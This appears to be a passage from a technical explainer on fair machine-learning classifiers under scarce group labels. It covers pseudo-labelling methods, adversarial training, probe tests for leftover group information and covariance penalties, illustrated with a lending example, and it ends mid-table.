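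When CGL helped, the gain didn't come from more accurate labels. At 10% known labels on UTKFace, 75.2% of CGL's labels were correct, compared with 77.7% of the estimator's hard labels. Jung and colleagues also tried an artificial estimator that kept every correct guess and replaced every wrong one with a random group. MFD produced a much fairer classifier with these labels than with the hard labels, and CGL's labels worked about as well as the artificial ones. The pattern of errors seems to matter more than a few points of accuracy.

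The results were less encouraging on COMPAS, a dataset of about 5,000 US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. With adversarial training and 25% of the groups known, CGL's gap was 18.0 points, compared with 14.0 for hard labels. With 10% known, CGL's gap was smaller, at 13.2 points compared with 19.6. Jung and colleagues warn that adversarial training is sensitive to wrong group labels, so CGL may do worse with it than expected.

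The COMPAS results also show why the gap should be read alongside accuracy, since a classifier that has learned little is less able to treat groups differently. With FairHSIC and 10% of the groups known, training on only the labelled defendants gave a gap of 9.4 points and 59.0% accuracy, compared with 14.4 points and 63.6% for CGL.

CGL can also use extra data without group labels. Jung and colleagues trained the estimator on all of UTKFace's true labels and used it to label 73,377 photographs from another collection. Adding these photographs reduced MFD's gap from 25.0 to 19.5 and raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 84.4%. It also reduced the gap under ordinary training, without any fairness method, from 39.0 to 24.0.

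### Training on confident cases

CGL keeps people whose group is uncertain in the data and gives them an uninformative label. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, remove them instead. They argue that if a model can't infer which group someone belongs to, it also can't easily discriminate against that person. Constraining the classifier's treatment of such people would then reduce accuracy and do little to improve fairness.

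Their system, FairDSR, trains two copies of the estimator. The first, called the student, learns from the people whose group is known. The second, the teacher, is a running average of the student's parameters over the course of training, which makes its estimates more stable. To measure uncertainty, FairDSR runs the teacher several times on the same person, each time with a different random set of the network's units switched off. It averages the resulting probabilities into p and computes the entropy:

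u = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The uncertainty score is 0 when the estimator is certain and 0.69 when p is one half. The student also learns to match the teacher on people with low uncertainty, including those whose group is unknown.

The basic version of FairDSR then trains the classifier, with a fairness constraint, only on people whose u is below a threshold. It drops everyone else, so the classifier doesn't learn from their outcomes either. A weighted version keeps everyone but gives uncertain people less weight. A third version trains only on uncertain people, with no fairness constraint.

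Kenfack and colleagues tested these versions with known groups for 20% of the people in each dataset. On Adult, drawn from US census data, the task was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000 while treating men and women alike. On COMPAS, the sensitive attribute was race. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap |
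|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 85.1 | 17.1 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| True groups | 82.9 | 0.5 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| Hard labels for everyone | 82.9 | 0.9 | 63.4 | 4.9 |
| CGL | 83.4 | 0.9 | 61.2 | 3.2 |
| FairDSR, confident people only | 83.0 | 0.7 | 67.6 | 8.5 |
| FairDSR, weighted | 84.6 | 3.2 | 67.2 | 2.7 |
| FairDSR, uncertain people only | 82.5 | 10.6 | 67.1 | 27.2 |

On Adult, the basic version is no better than CGL, and even plain hard labels do almost as well as true groups. The estimator identifies sex correctly for 85% of people there, so there may be little room to improve. The weighted version looks much better on COMPAS, where it is almost 4 points more accurate than training on the true groups and has a similar gap.

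The best threshold differed between datasets. On Adult, it kept people whose estimated probability of belonging to one group was at least about 91%, while on COMPAS the cutoff was about 71%. Finding the best threshold requires validation data with known groups, and the lender has almost none. The smallest labelled set that Kenfack and colleagues tried, 3% of Adult, contained about 1,465 people.

The version that trains on people whose group is uncertain is attractive because it imposes no constraint based on guessed groups, although it still needs an estimator to find those people. In one experiment on Adult, a model trained only on them had a parity gap of 0.9 points, compared with 12.3 for a model trained only on people whose group was predicted with confidence. But its accuracy was only 77%, and about three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted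 a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate and have no gap.

Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that their method may leave out some groups. The estimator tends to be more confident about well-represented groups, and stricter thresholds can widen the difference. They found that enough members of the smaller groups remained in their datasets, but they still warn of a risk of unequal harm. In the loan example, members of group 1 who live in areas typical of group 0 might mostly fall below the threshold. The lender would then enforce fairness for the most recognisable members of group 1 and have no evidence about the others.

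The argument behind FairDSR is also weaker when group labels are scarce. An estimator may be uncertain because a person's features reveal little about their group, or because it was trained on only 200 examples. In the second case, a classifier trained on 100,000 outcomes could still learn a pattern that the estimator could not, and use it to treat those people differently by group.

### Missing labels and wrong labels

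Whether to leave someone out depends on how much more harm a wrong label does than a missing one. *FairSplit* gives some indication from tests on face photographs, where the sensitive attribute was sex. People with missing labels counted towards the ordinary training loss but not the fairness terms (the fifth option above). Wrong labels came from flipping the true ones at random. The table gives the parity gap in points, which was 52.8 with ordinary training.

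| Share of labels affected | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |

Having 10% of the labels wrong did about as much harm as having 30% missing. This suggests a rough rule of leaving out people whose group is uncertain if the estimator would be wrong about more than a third of them. With two groups, that means dropping people whose more likely group has a probability below about 67%, close to the 70% cut-off in the loan example.

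The harm from wrong labels probably grows quickly because of how *FairSplit* measures dependence. Flipping a share f of the labels multiplies their covariance with any feature by 1 − 2f, and the method's penalty depends on the square of that covariance. The penalty keeps 64% of its strength when 10% of the labels are flipped, and 16% when 30% are flipped. A method with a different penalty could therefore have a different break-even point.

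The lender's estimator misclassifies 14% of applicants, a rate between the two tested levels. But *FairSplit* spread its errors evenly across everyone, whereas a real estimator makes most of its errors on people who are hard to classify. A threshold can remove those errors if the estimator tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### Labels from clusters and neighbours

Instead of training an estimator, a lender could cluster people with similar features and treat each cluster as a group. KSMOTE, which Kenfack and colleagues included for comparison, does this without any known groups and adds examples from the smaller clusters. On Adult, its parity gap was 30.2 points, far worse than the 17.1 from ordinary training, and on COMPAS it made no difference. Clusters reflect the largest differences in the data, which may be in age or occupation rather than the sensitive attribute.

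Knowing the true group of a few people can help tie the guesses to the right attribute. Kenfack and colleagues also assigned each person a group based on their nearest labelled neighbours. In a set of celebrity photographs described by 40 facial attributes, 95% of the guesses of sex were right, and the results were comparable to those with true groups. On Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of law students, the method gave a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than a neural network estimator.

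The effect of bad labels also depends on how the fairness method uses them. Within each outcome, the compression method in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* averages the features of each group and gives every group's average equal weight, so that the largest group doesn't dominate. If the labels were completely random, all the group averages would be about the same, and the method would have the same target as ordinary compression. Random errors therefore mostly reduce the benefit without making the result worse than the baseline. This may partly explain why the method remained less biased than its baseline with only 5% of the true labels.

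### When each choice suits

| Choice | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels for everyone | The estimator is right about nearly everyone, or the fairness method needs one group per person | A 51% guess counts as much as a certain one |
| Soft labels | The probabilities are accurate and the fairness method accepts them | Overconfident probabilities distort the measured gap |
| Hard labels above a threshold, everyone else dropped | There is plenty of data, and confident cases include enough members of every group | The classifier learns nothing from the people dropped, who may come mostly from one group |
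| Random labels for uncertain people | The fairness method needs a group for everyone, but many guesses are unreliable | Random labels add noise, particularly in adversarial training |
| Uncertain people left out of the fairness term only | The estimator would be wrong about more than roughly a third of them | Nothing constrains how the classifier treats them |

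## Adversarial training on pseudo-labels

Once every applicant has a pseudo-label, the lender can train the classifier to make those labels hard for an adversary to predict from the representation h alone. Applicants with the same pseudo-label form a pseudo-group.

Write a(h) for the adversary's estimate of the probability that an applicant has pseudo-label 1. Dai and Wang score the adversary with

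L_A = E[log a(h) | ŝ = 1] + E[log(1 − a(h)) | ŝ = 0]

The first term is an average over applicants labelled 1, and the second is an average over applicants labelled 0. A perfect score is zero, and an adversary that always answers 0.5 scores 2 log 0.5 = −1.39. Training adjusts the adversary to make L_A as large as possible. It adjusts the classifier to make L_A small while also keeping the ordinary prediction loss, L_C, small. Together these goals form a minimax objective:

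min over the classifier, max over the adversary: L_C + λ L_A

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to remove group information.

### One training step

Training repeats four steps thousands of times, each time with a small batch of applicants:

1. The classifier computes h and a prediction ŷ for each applicant.
2. The adversary computes a(h) for each applicant.
3. The training program changes the adversary's parameters slightly, in the direction that raises L_A.
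4. It changes the classifier's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers L_C + λ L_A.

Suppose an applicant has pseudo-label 1 and the adversary assigns that label a probability of 0.8. Step 3 raises this probability, perhaps by giving more weight to a component of h that reflects postcode. Step 4 lowers it by making that component depend less on postcode. If postcode also helps predict repayment, minimizing L_C favors keeping that dependence, and λ determines which effect is stronger.

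Many systems combine steps 3 and 4 by placing a gradient reversal layer between the classifier and the adversary. This layer passes h to the adversary unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it to the classifier, so the classifier's update hinders the adversary instead of helping it.

L_C stops the classifier from giving every applicant the same h, which would defeat any adversary but be useless for lending. Only L_C requires repayment records, so L_A can also include applicants whom the lender refused.

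### Earlier versions with true labels

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) brought adversarial training to fairness from domain adaptation, which FairDA also uses. Edwards and Storkey alternated between updating the adversary and updating the other networks, using census and hospital data in which everyone's group was known.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, asked how many group labels the adversary needs. They predicted high income on the Adult dataset, where ordinary training gave a parity gap of 19.1 points between men and women. Knowing the sex of only 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, was usually enough to affect fairness significantly. The adversary learned from those 500 true labels alone, so pseudo-labels may be unnecessary. But the lender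 has fewer labels, and FairGNN was less fair without its estimator.

The makeup of the adversary's training sample mattered more than its size. An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than one trained on a random sample, and its results varied less between runs. However, accuracy fell further. L_A has a similar balance because it averages over each pseudo-group separately.

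Beutel and colleagues also showed how to change the fairness criterion by changing the adversary's training data. Training the adversary on people with both outcomes pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, while training it only on people with a positive outcome pushes the classifier towards equal opportunity. A lender that wanted equal opportunity would therefore train the adversary only on applicants who repaid.

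In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary the prediction ŷ instead of h. They used the predicted probability because a yes/no decision would block the training signal from reaching the classifier. They also removed the component of each accuracy update that would affect the adversary's loss, so that improving accuracy would not make the adversary's task easier.

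On Adult, they aimed for equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal opportunity. The model had missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and adversarial training reduced this gap from 8.3 percentage points to 1.1. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap narrowed mostly because the model missed more high-earning men. Their rate rose from 36.7% to 43.5%, while the rate for women fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%.

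An adversary on ŷ has an easier task because its input is a single number. If training succeeds, the lender's own decisions satisfy parity, but another model trained on h might not. An adversary on h offers broader protection but reduces accuracy more. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared the two targets on Dutch census data, using methods other than adversarial training. Aligning only the predicted scores gave an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for aligning the whole representation. Both reduced the parity gap to less than one point.

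### What a perfect adversary achieves

For a particular h, let p₁ and p₀ be its probability densities in pseudo-groups 1 and 0. This h contributes

p₁ log a + p₀ log(1 − a)

to L_A. The best answer a makes the derivative zero:

p₁/a − p₀/(1 − a) = 0, so a = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

If h is three times as common in pseudo-group 1, for example, the best answer is 0.75.

Now let m = (p₁ + p₀)/2 be the average of the two densities. The best answer is then p₁/2m, and one minus that answer is p₀/2m. Substituting them into L_A gives

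L_A = E₁[log(p₁/2m)] + E₀[log(p₀/2m)]
= −2 log 2 + E₁[log(p₁/m)] + E₀[log(p₀/m)]
= −log 4 + 2 JSD(p₁, p₀)

E₁ and E₀ are averages over the two pseudo-groups. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and equals half the sum of the last two averages. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so against a perfect adversary, L_A reaches its minimum of −log 4, or −1.386, only when h has the same distribution in both pseudo-groups.

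### Why noisy labels can be enough

The lender wants h to have the same distribution in the two true groups. Dai and Wang prove that giving h the same distribution in the two pseudo-groups achieves this under two conditions. The first is the independent-error assumption, which may well fail in practice. The second is that the pseudo-labels carry some information, so that the proportion of people who truly belong to group 1 differs between the pseudo-groups.

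Let q₁ be the share of applicants labelled 1 who truly belong to group 1, and q₀ the share of applicants labelled 0 who do. Each pseudo-group is a mixture of the two true groups. Under the independent-error assumption, members of group 1 have the same distribution of h whichever label they received, and so do members of group 0. This gives

p(h | ŝ = 1) = q₁ p(h | s = 1) + (1 − q₁) p(h | s = 0)
p(h | ŝ = 0) = q₀ p(h | s = 1) + (1 − q₀) p(h | s = 0)

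Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p(h | ŝ = 1) − p(h | ŝ = 0) = (q₁ − q₀) [p(h | s = 1) − p(h | s = 0)]

When L_A reaches its minimum, the left side is zero for every h. Since q₁ and q₀ differ, the expression in square brackets must also be zero, so the true groups have the same distribution of h. The classifier computes ŷ from h alone, so the true groups also have the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity.

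Dai and Wang divide where this proof subtracts, but the subtraction also shows what happens before training reaches the minimum. Any difference between the true groups appears between the pseudo-groups multiplied by q₁ − q₀, so this factor shrinks the gap. In the loan example, 32,000 of the 38,000 applicants labelled 1 are true members, as are 8,000 of the 62,000 labelled 0:

q₁ − q₀ = 0.842 − 0.129 = 0.713

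The true gap of 20 points therefore appears as a proxy gap of 14.3 points. Counting applicants gives the same gap, since the lender approves 12,600 of the applicants labelled 1 (33.2%) and 29,400 of those labelled 0 (47.4%).

To estimate the true gap, the lender has to divide the proxy gap by the factor. If a proxy gap of 1 point remains after training, the true gap would be 1.4 points in this example, or 10 points with a factor of 0.1.

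An estimator doesn't have to be especially bad to produce a factor that low. Suppose group 1 made up 2% of applicants, and the estimator found 80% of its members and wrongly included 10% of everyone else. Most people labelled 1 would then be non-members, and the factor would be 0.14, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as less than 3.

FairGNN uses soft pseudo-labels in L_A to make training more stable. The proof still works with them, but the factor has a different value.

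### Stopping short of the minimum

The theorem applies only at the minimum, and the value of L_A is a poor guide to how close training is to it. Suppose the adversary's only input is whether the lender approved each applicant. With approval rates of 33.2% and 47.4% in the two pseudo-groups, a perfect adversary scores −1.365, only 0.021 above the minimum. Training therefore looks almost finished, although the true gap in approval rates is still 20 percentage points.

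This happens because the divergence depends roughly on the square of the gap, so halving a small gap removes about three quarters of the divergence. Noisy labels weaken the training signal in the same way. A factor of 0.713 reduces it by about half, and a factor of 0.1 reduces it by about 99%. The lender can raise λ to compensate, but this also amplifies random variation between batches.

In practice, adversarial training can also fail to converge. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) lists instability and a lack of formal guarantees as recognised limitations of adversarial methods. Edwards and Storkey explain that the two networks have to be fairly evenly matched. If the adversary is too good, the classifier receives only a weak training signal, and if the adversary is too poor, the signal is uninformative. They tried pausing the adversary's updates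 when its accuracy exceeded 90%, and the other network's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes improved the results.

Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", because badly chosen settings quickly make it diverge. They prove that their method reaches the desired criterion if it converges, but acknowledge that most neural networks don't satisfy the proof's assumptions. Without adjustments, their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, the intended criterion. It helped to gradually increase the adversary's weight while making the classifier's updates smaller.

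Some failures are easy to notice. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict whether tweets were positive or negative while hiding the author's race. When they set the adversary's weight to five times its default, accuracy on the main task stayed at 50%, the same as guessing. A lender might also see large differences between runs with identical settings. Failures are more worrying when training looks successful but h still reveals the group.

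### What a fresh probe finds

To check for this, researchers freeze the finished classifier and train a new model, called a probe, to predict the group from h. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the adversary ended with an accuracy of 49.0%, which suggested that no information about race remained. A fresh probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. On new tweets it reached 59.7%.

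The same thing happened in three other experiments. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the lowest result from any of the stronger adversaries tested.

| Main task and hidden attribute | No adversary | Standard adversary | Best stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | not reported |
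| Whether a tweet mentions another user, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 54.1 |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 53.2 |

Adversarial training removed some information, especially about race. But the adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every experiment, so it did not show how much information remained. One likely reason is that the network only has to defeat the current adversary, whereas a probe can adapt to a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets whose authors' race remained easiest to identify contained rarer words, which may have received too few updates during training.

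The race labels in this dataset were themselves estimated from the tweets' words and locations. The experiment therefore in effect tested pseudo-labels, and the probe's accuracy in predicting the tweet authors' true race is unknown.

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six datasets, using automated machine learning to search for the best probe. On COMPAS, a classifier trained with gradient reversal made mostly fair decisions at high fairness weights, but probes could still recover the group from its representation. The authors suggest that a classifier can appear fair only because it has become less accurate.

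They also explain this theoretically. In a network with no randomness and a one-to-one activation function, such as a sigmoid, different inputs produce different representations. The network can move two people's vectors very close together but cannot merge them, so it never loses the information that separates them. If the inputs reveal anything about the group, such a network cannot reach the exact minimum that Dai and Wang's theorem requires. This result assumes unlimited numerical precision and doesn't cover the widely used ReLU activation, although a ReLU version of the adversarial classifier also did not consistently remove the information.

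Recent work has found the same problem elsewhere. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested whether patients' recorded gender could be predicted from the representations of language models that summarise text. Training against a two-layer adversary reduced the accuracy of a newly trained logistic regression probe only from 76.9% to 70.0%, even though the probe was a simpler model than the adversary. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), logistic regression also recovered a considerable amount of group information after adversarial training, though usually less when the adversary had more weight.

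Methods without an adversary also leave some group information behind. On five tabular datasets, Parikh and colleagues used normalizing flows, which are reversible networks that can match two groups' distributions directly. The best of several probes had an AUC between 0.63 and 0.93 after ordinary training, and between 0.52 and 0.58 after the strongest alignment. On two chest X-ray tasks, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.62 on one and 0.64 on the other.

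### What the leftover information means

The accuracy of the best possible probe limits the parity gap of any yes/no decision based on h. If that probe is right 56% of the time, averaged over the two groups, the gap can be at most 12 points, which is twice the 6 points by which the probe's accuracy exceeds 50%. The lender's actual gap may be much smaller, because its classifier doesn't have to use the information the probe found.

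Using pseudo-labels also moves the probe's result closer to 50%. Under the independent-error assumption, its distance from 50% on pseudo-labels equals the distance on true groups multiplied by q₁ − q₀. In the loan example, 56% on pseudo-labels would correspond to about 58% on true groups. If q₁ − q₀ were 0.1, 52% on pseudo-labels would correspond to 70% on true groups.

Leftover information is a bigger problem if the lender shares h with other companies. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warned that users with more powerful models than the original adversary might be able to recover the attribute, which would also make it hard for auditors to certify the data as fair.

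Removing all group information also has drawbacks. Parikh and colleagues cite a result that, under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their true outcome rates. If 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 would repay, a lender's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 points. In a version of the Dutch data with large differences in outcomes, aligning the groups reduced the parity gap from 30 points to 1, but widened the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. Aligning people only with others who had the same outcome kept the error-rate gap at 3 points and preserved almost all the accuracy, but left a parity gap of 27 points.

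### Stronger adversaries and alternatives

An obvious remedy is a stronger adversary. FairGNN's adversary is a linear classifier, which can do no better than chance once the average h is the same in both pseudo-groups. But equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score above zero. Half of the first group score 1 and half score −1, while a quarter of the second group score 3 and the rest score −1. Both groups average zero, but the lender approves 50% of the first group and 25% of the second.

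Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher weights and several adversaries at once. Each change helped in some experiments, but none worked best in all of them or removed all the information. For hiding race in the sentiment task, five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, while two adversaries increased it to 57.4%. With ten, the model could not learn the main task at all. Restarting the adversary from scratch at intervals didn't help.

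Using several adversaries may add little if they all detect the same pattern. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) therefore encouraged each adversary to learn different internal features from the others. They report substantially less bias and more stable training than with standard adversarial methods.

Maximum-entropy methods train the classifier to make the adversary uncertain rather than to maximise its error. Maximising the error can go too far, since an adversary that is wrong 60% of the time reveals as much as one that is right 60% of the time. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) reports an attacker accuracy of 62% on Adult for its version, compared with 65% to 68% for earlier methods. This is weak evidence if the hidden attribute is sex, as it usually is with Adult. About 67% of the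 people in that dataset are men, so always guessing "man" would be more accurate than the attacker.

Changing the representation may be more effective. In Cerrato and colleagues' tests, methods that added randomness to h or rounded it to a few values removed much more information, and at high fairness weights the probes did little better than guessing. *FairSplit* replaces the adversary with a direct penalty on statistical dependence between h and the group, and proves that this dependence limits the difference between the groups' average scores. Limiting that difference alone wouldn't ensure equal approval rates, but the training penalty reaches zero only when h and the group are independent.

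A lender can also test the classifier before using it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) trains a nearly optimal adversary against each candidate representation and uses it to estimate the largest parity gap that any later model could produce. With pseudo-labels, such a test would bound only the proxy gap, and the lender would still have to divide by q₁ − q₀ to bound the true gap.

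Dai and Wang's own response to unstable training was to add a covariance penalty, which acts directly on the predictions and needs no adversary.

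## Minimising covariance with pseudo-labels

Covariance penalties go back to Zafar and colleagues, who used true group labels and mostly linear classifiers.

### A constraint for linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

d = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

It approves everyone whose score d is at least zero. The further d is from zero, the further the applicant is from the decision boundary.

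Zafar and colleagues wanted to enforce the "80% rule" from US employment practice, under which one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the other's. The lender fails this test because its 30% approval rate for one group is only 60% of the 50% rate for the other. The rule is hard to use in training because approval rates change only when someone crosses the boundary, and a small change in the weights usually moves nobody across it. The training program therefore can't use the rates to work out which way to adjust the weights.

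The covariance between group and score changes smoothly, so Zafar and colleagues limited that instead:

|(1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) dᵢ| ≤ c

Here s̄ is the share of people in group 1, and c sets how strict the constraint is. For a linear classifier the covariance is simply

θ₁ Cov(s, x₁) + θ₂ Cov(s, x₂) + …

Each Cov(s, xⱼ) is a fixed number, so the constraint is linear in the weights. If two sets of weights satisfy it, so does any average of them, which makes the constraint convex. Logistic regression also has a convex loss, so training can find the best permitted classifier, whereas adversarial training may get stuck at a worse one.

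Under this formula, the lender needs pseudo-labels only to estimate each feature's covariance with group membership, which it can do before training starts. Suppose income and length of credit history are the only features, and both have a covariance of −0.1 with membership of group 1. With c = 0, the two weights must sum to zero, so if a high income counts in an applicant's favour, a long credit history must count against them. Other features could offset the covariance in more sensible ways, but the constraint does not ensure that they do.

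In tests on the Adult data and a bank's marketing data, tighter limits on the covariance brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together. On Adult, the classifiers predicted a high income for fewer men and more women. The bank data recorded whether customers opened a deposit account, and the sensitive attribute was whether they were aged 25 to 60. The classifiers narrowed the gap there only by taking positive predictions away from younger and older customers. Zafar and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, which minimises the covariance while limiting the loss of accuracy. It can also guarantee that particular people keep their positive predictions, but it was less accurate at the same level of fairness.

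### The penalty for neural networks

A neural network's score isn't linear in its parameters, so the constraint is no longer convex. The usual approach is to add the absolute covariance to the prediction loss, with pseudo-labels in place of true groups:

L_C + β |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)|

During training, ŷ is the predicted probability of repayment, because a yes/no decision would bring back the jumps. The weight β sets the balance between accuracy and fairness.

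For two groups, the covariance has a simple meaning. Let p be group 1's share of applicants, and let m₁ and m₀ be the mean scores of groups 1 and 0. Then E[sŷ] = p m₁ and E[ŷ] = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, so

Cov(s, ŷ) = p m₁ − p [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

If ŷ is the final decision, the means are approval rates, and the loan example gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.048, as before. The factor p(1 − p) brings the covariance closer to zero when a group is small. If group 1 made up 2% of applicants, the same 20-point gap would produce a covariance of about −0.004. A lender should therefore divide the covariance by p(1 − p) before judging whether it is small enough.

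Batch size also matters. If the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, a batch of 200 applicants will often have a covariance of about 0.01 by chance, which corresponds to a difference of about 4 points in mean scores. Once the real difference is smaller than this, the penalty mostly responds to noise.

### Equal averages and unequal approval rates

Like FairGNN's linear adversary, a covariance penalty can equalise mean scores without equalising approval rates. Suppose half of group 0 score 0.9 and the other half score 0.1, while everyone in group 1 scores 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so the covariance is zero. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. With a cut-off of 0.4, it approves half of group 0 and all of group 1.

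Moving the cut-off is equivalent to adding a constant to every score, which never changes the covariance. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves this and shows on artificial data that two parallel decision boundaries can have the same covariance but very different parity gaps.

Equal approval rates don't require equal means either. If half of group 1 scored 0.7 and half scored 0.1, a cut-off of 0.6 would approve 50% of each group, but group 1's mean would be 0.4 and the other group's 0.5. The penalty would then push the classifier away from a fair result. Zafar and colleagues write that equal approval rates imply a covariance of about zero in a large sample, but this is true only in special cases.

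Lohaus and colleagues tested the constraint on six datasets, four of which are in the table. They used the true groups and required the covariance to be zero in training. The flexible classifier can draw curved boundaries. The score difference is the absolute difference between the groups' mean scores on new data, and the parity gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset and classifier | Score difference, no constraint | Score difference, constraint | Parity gap, no constraint | Parity gap, constraint |
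|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 0.86 | 0.00 | 25 | 0 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.52 | 0.02 | 21 | 20 |
| Celebrity photographs, linear | 0.51 | 0.02 | 25 | 21 |
| Celebrity photographs, flexible | 0.46 | 0.02 | 20 | 17 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 | 0.03 | 17 | 3 |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50 | 0.07 | 16 | 13 |
| COMPAS, linear | 0.47 | 0.01 | 20 | 3 |
| COMPAS, flexible | 0.39 | 0.24 | 20 | 12 |

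With the flexible classifier on Adult, the constraint removed almost all of the score difference but left the parity gap almost unchanged. The linear classifier reached a gap of zero, but its 24% error rate equalled that of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

Flexible classifiers do worse because they can change a few people's scores without affecting anyone else's. If group 1's mean score is one point too low, raising the scores of 1% of its members by 100 points each makes the means equal but raises the approval rate by at most one percentage point. Using probabilities, which can't change that much, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Raising the predicted probabilities of the 12,000 approved members of group 1 by 0.3 each would raise the group's mean by 0.09 without any new approvals.

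### Closer approximations

Lohaus and colleagues proposed SearchFair, which measures the parity gap itself. It trains classifiers with different weights on a fairness term, ranging from weights that leave one group ahead to weights that leave the other ahead. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight in this range must give a gap of zero. SearchFair finds that weight by repeatedly halving the range.

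On the datasets in the table, SearchFair's gaps were between 0 and 3 points, except for a gap of 7 points with the flexible classifier on COMPAS. On the celebrity photographs, its linear classifier had a gap of 2 points but mean scores that differed by 0.42, so approval rates can be nearly equal without equal means. The small gaps sometimes came with a loss of accuracy. On Adult, both SearchFair classifiers made about as many errors as giving everyone the same answer, and so did the linear one on COMPAS.

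Other methods keep a penalty but replace the score with something closer to a yes/no decision. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) attributes part of the problem to people with extreme scores, who made up 7.61%, 5.12% and 0.82% of the three datasets it examined. It passes the score through a sigmoid curve, σ(wd), so that every value lies between 0 and 1. With w = 1, this is the probability that logistic regression already produces. A larger w makes the curve steeper, which brings the result closer to a plain yes or no. For example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.62 when w = 1 and 0.99 when w = 10.

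*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses tanh(3 max(0, d)), which equals 0 for everyone below the cut-off, 0.29 at a score of 0.1 and 0.91 at 0.5. The method works with neural networks, and in the paper's tests on four datasets it generally lost less accuracy than SearchFair or Zafar and colleagues' constraint. A steeper curve approximates the decision better but is harder to train with, because it is nearly flat except close to the cut-off. The paper's curve is completely flat below the cut-off, so the fairness term does not directly change the scores of rejected applicants. It can reduce the gap most directly by lowering the scores of approved members of the favoured group.

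### How wrong labels change the covariance

The lender has to calculate its penalty from pseudo-labels. Under the independent-error assumption, the average hard label is 0.8 among members of group 1 and 0.1 among members of group 0, whatever the classifier predicts for them. The average label is therefore 0.1 + 0.7s. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so

Cov(ŝ, ŷ) = 0.7 Cov(s, ŷ) = 0.7 × (−0.048) = −0.0336

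Counting applicants gives the same answer. The lender approves 12,600 of the 38,000 applicants labelled 1, so the covariance is 0.126 − 0.38 × 0.42 = −0.0336. The factor differs slightly from 0.713, the factor by which the parity gap shrinks, because the pseudo-groups aren't the same size as the true groups.

As with an adversary, this shrinkage matters only if training stops before the covariance reaches zero. A limit of c = 0.01 on the pseudo-labels allows a true covariance of 0.014, which corresponds to a difference of 6 points in mean scores. The lender can correct for this by multiplying c by 0.7 or dividing the penalty's weight β by 0.7.

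Noise in the pseudo-labels weakens a covariance penalty less than it weakens an adversary. With an attenuation factor of 0.1, the penalty's effect on the classifier falls to a tenth, while the adversary's training signal falls to about a hundredth.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, tested several methods on the Adult dataset after flipping the recorded sex of 20% of the people in the training data. They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' true positive rates by the higher, so 1 means equal opportunity. The table gives averages over 100 runs, using test data in which sex was recorded correctly.

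| Method | Correct training labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.833 | 0.833 |
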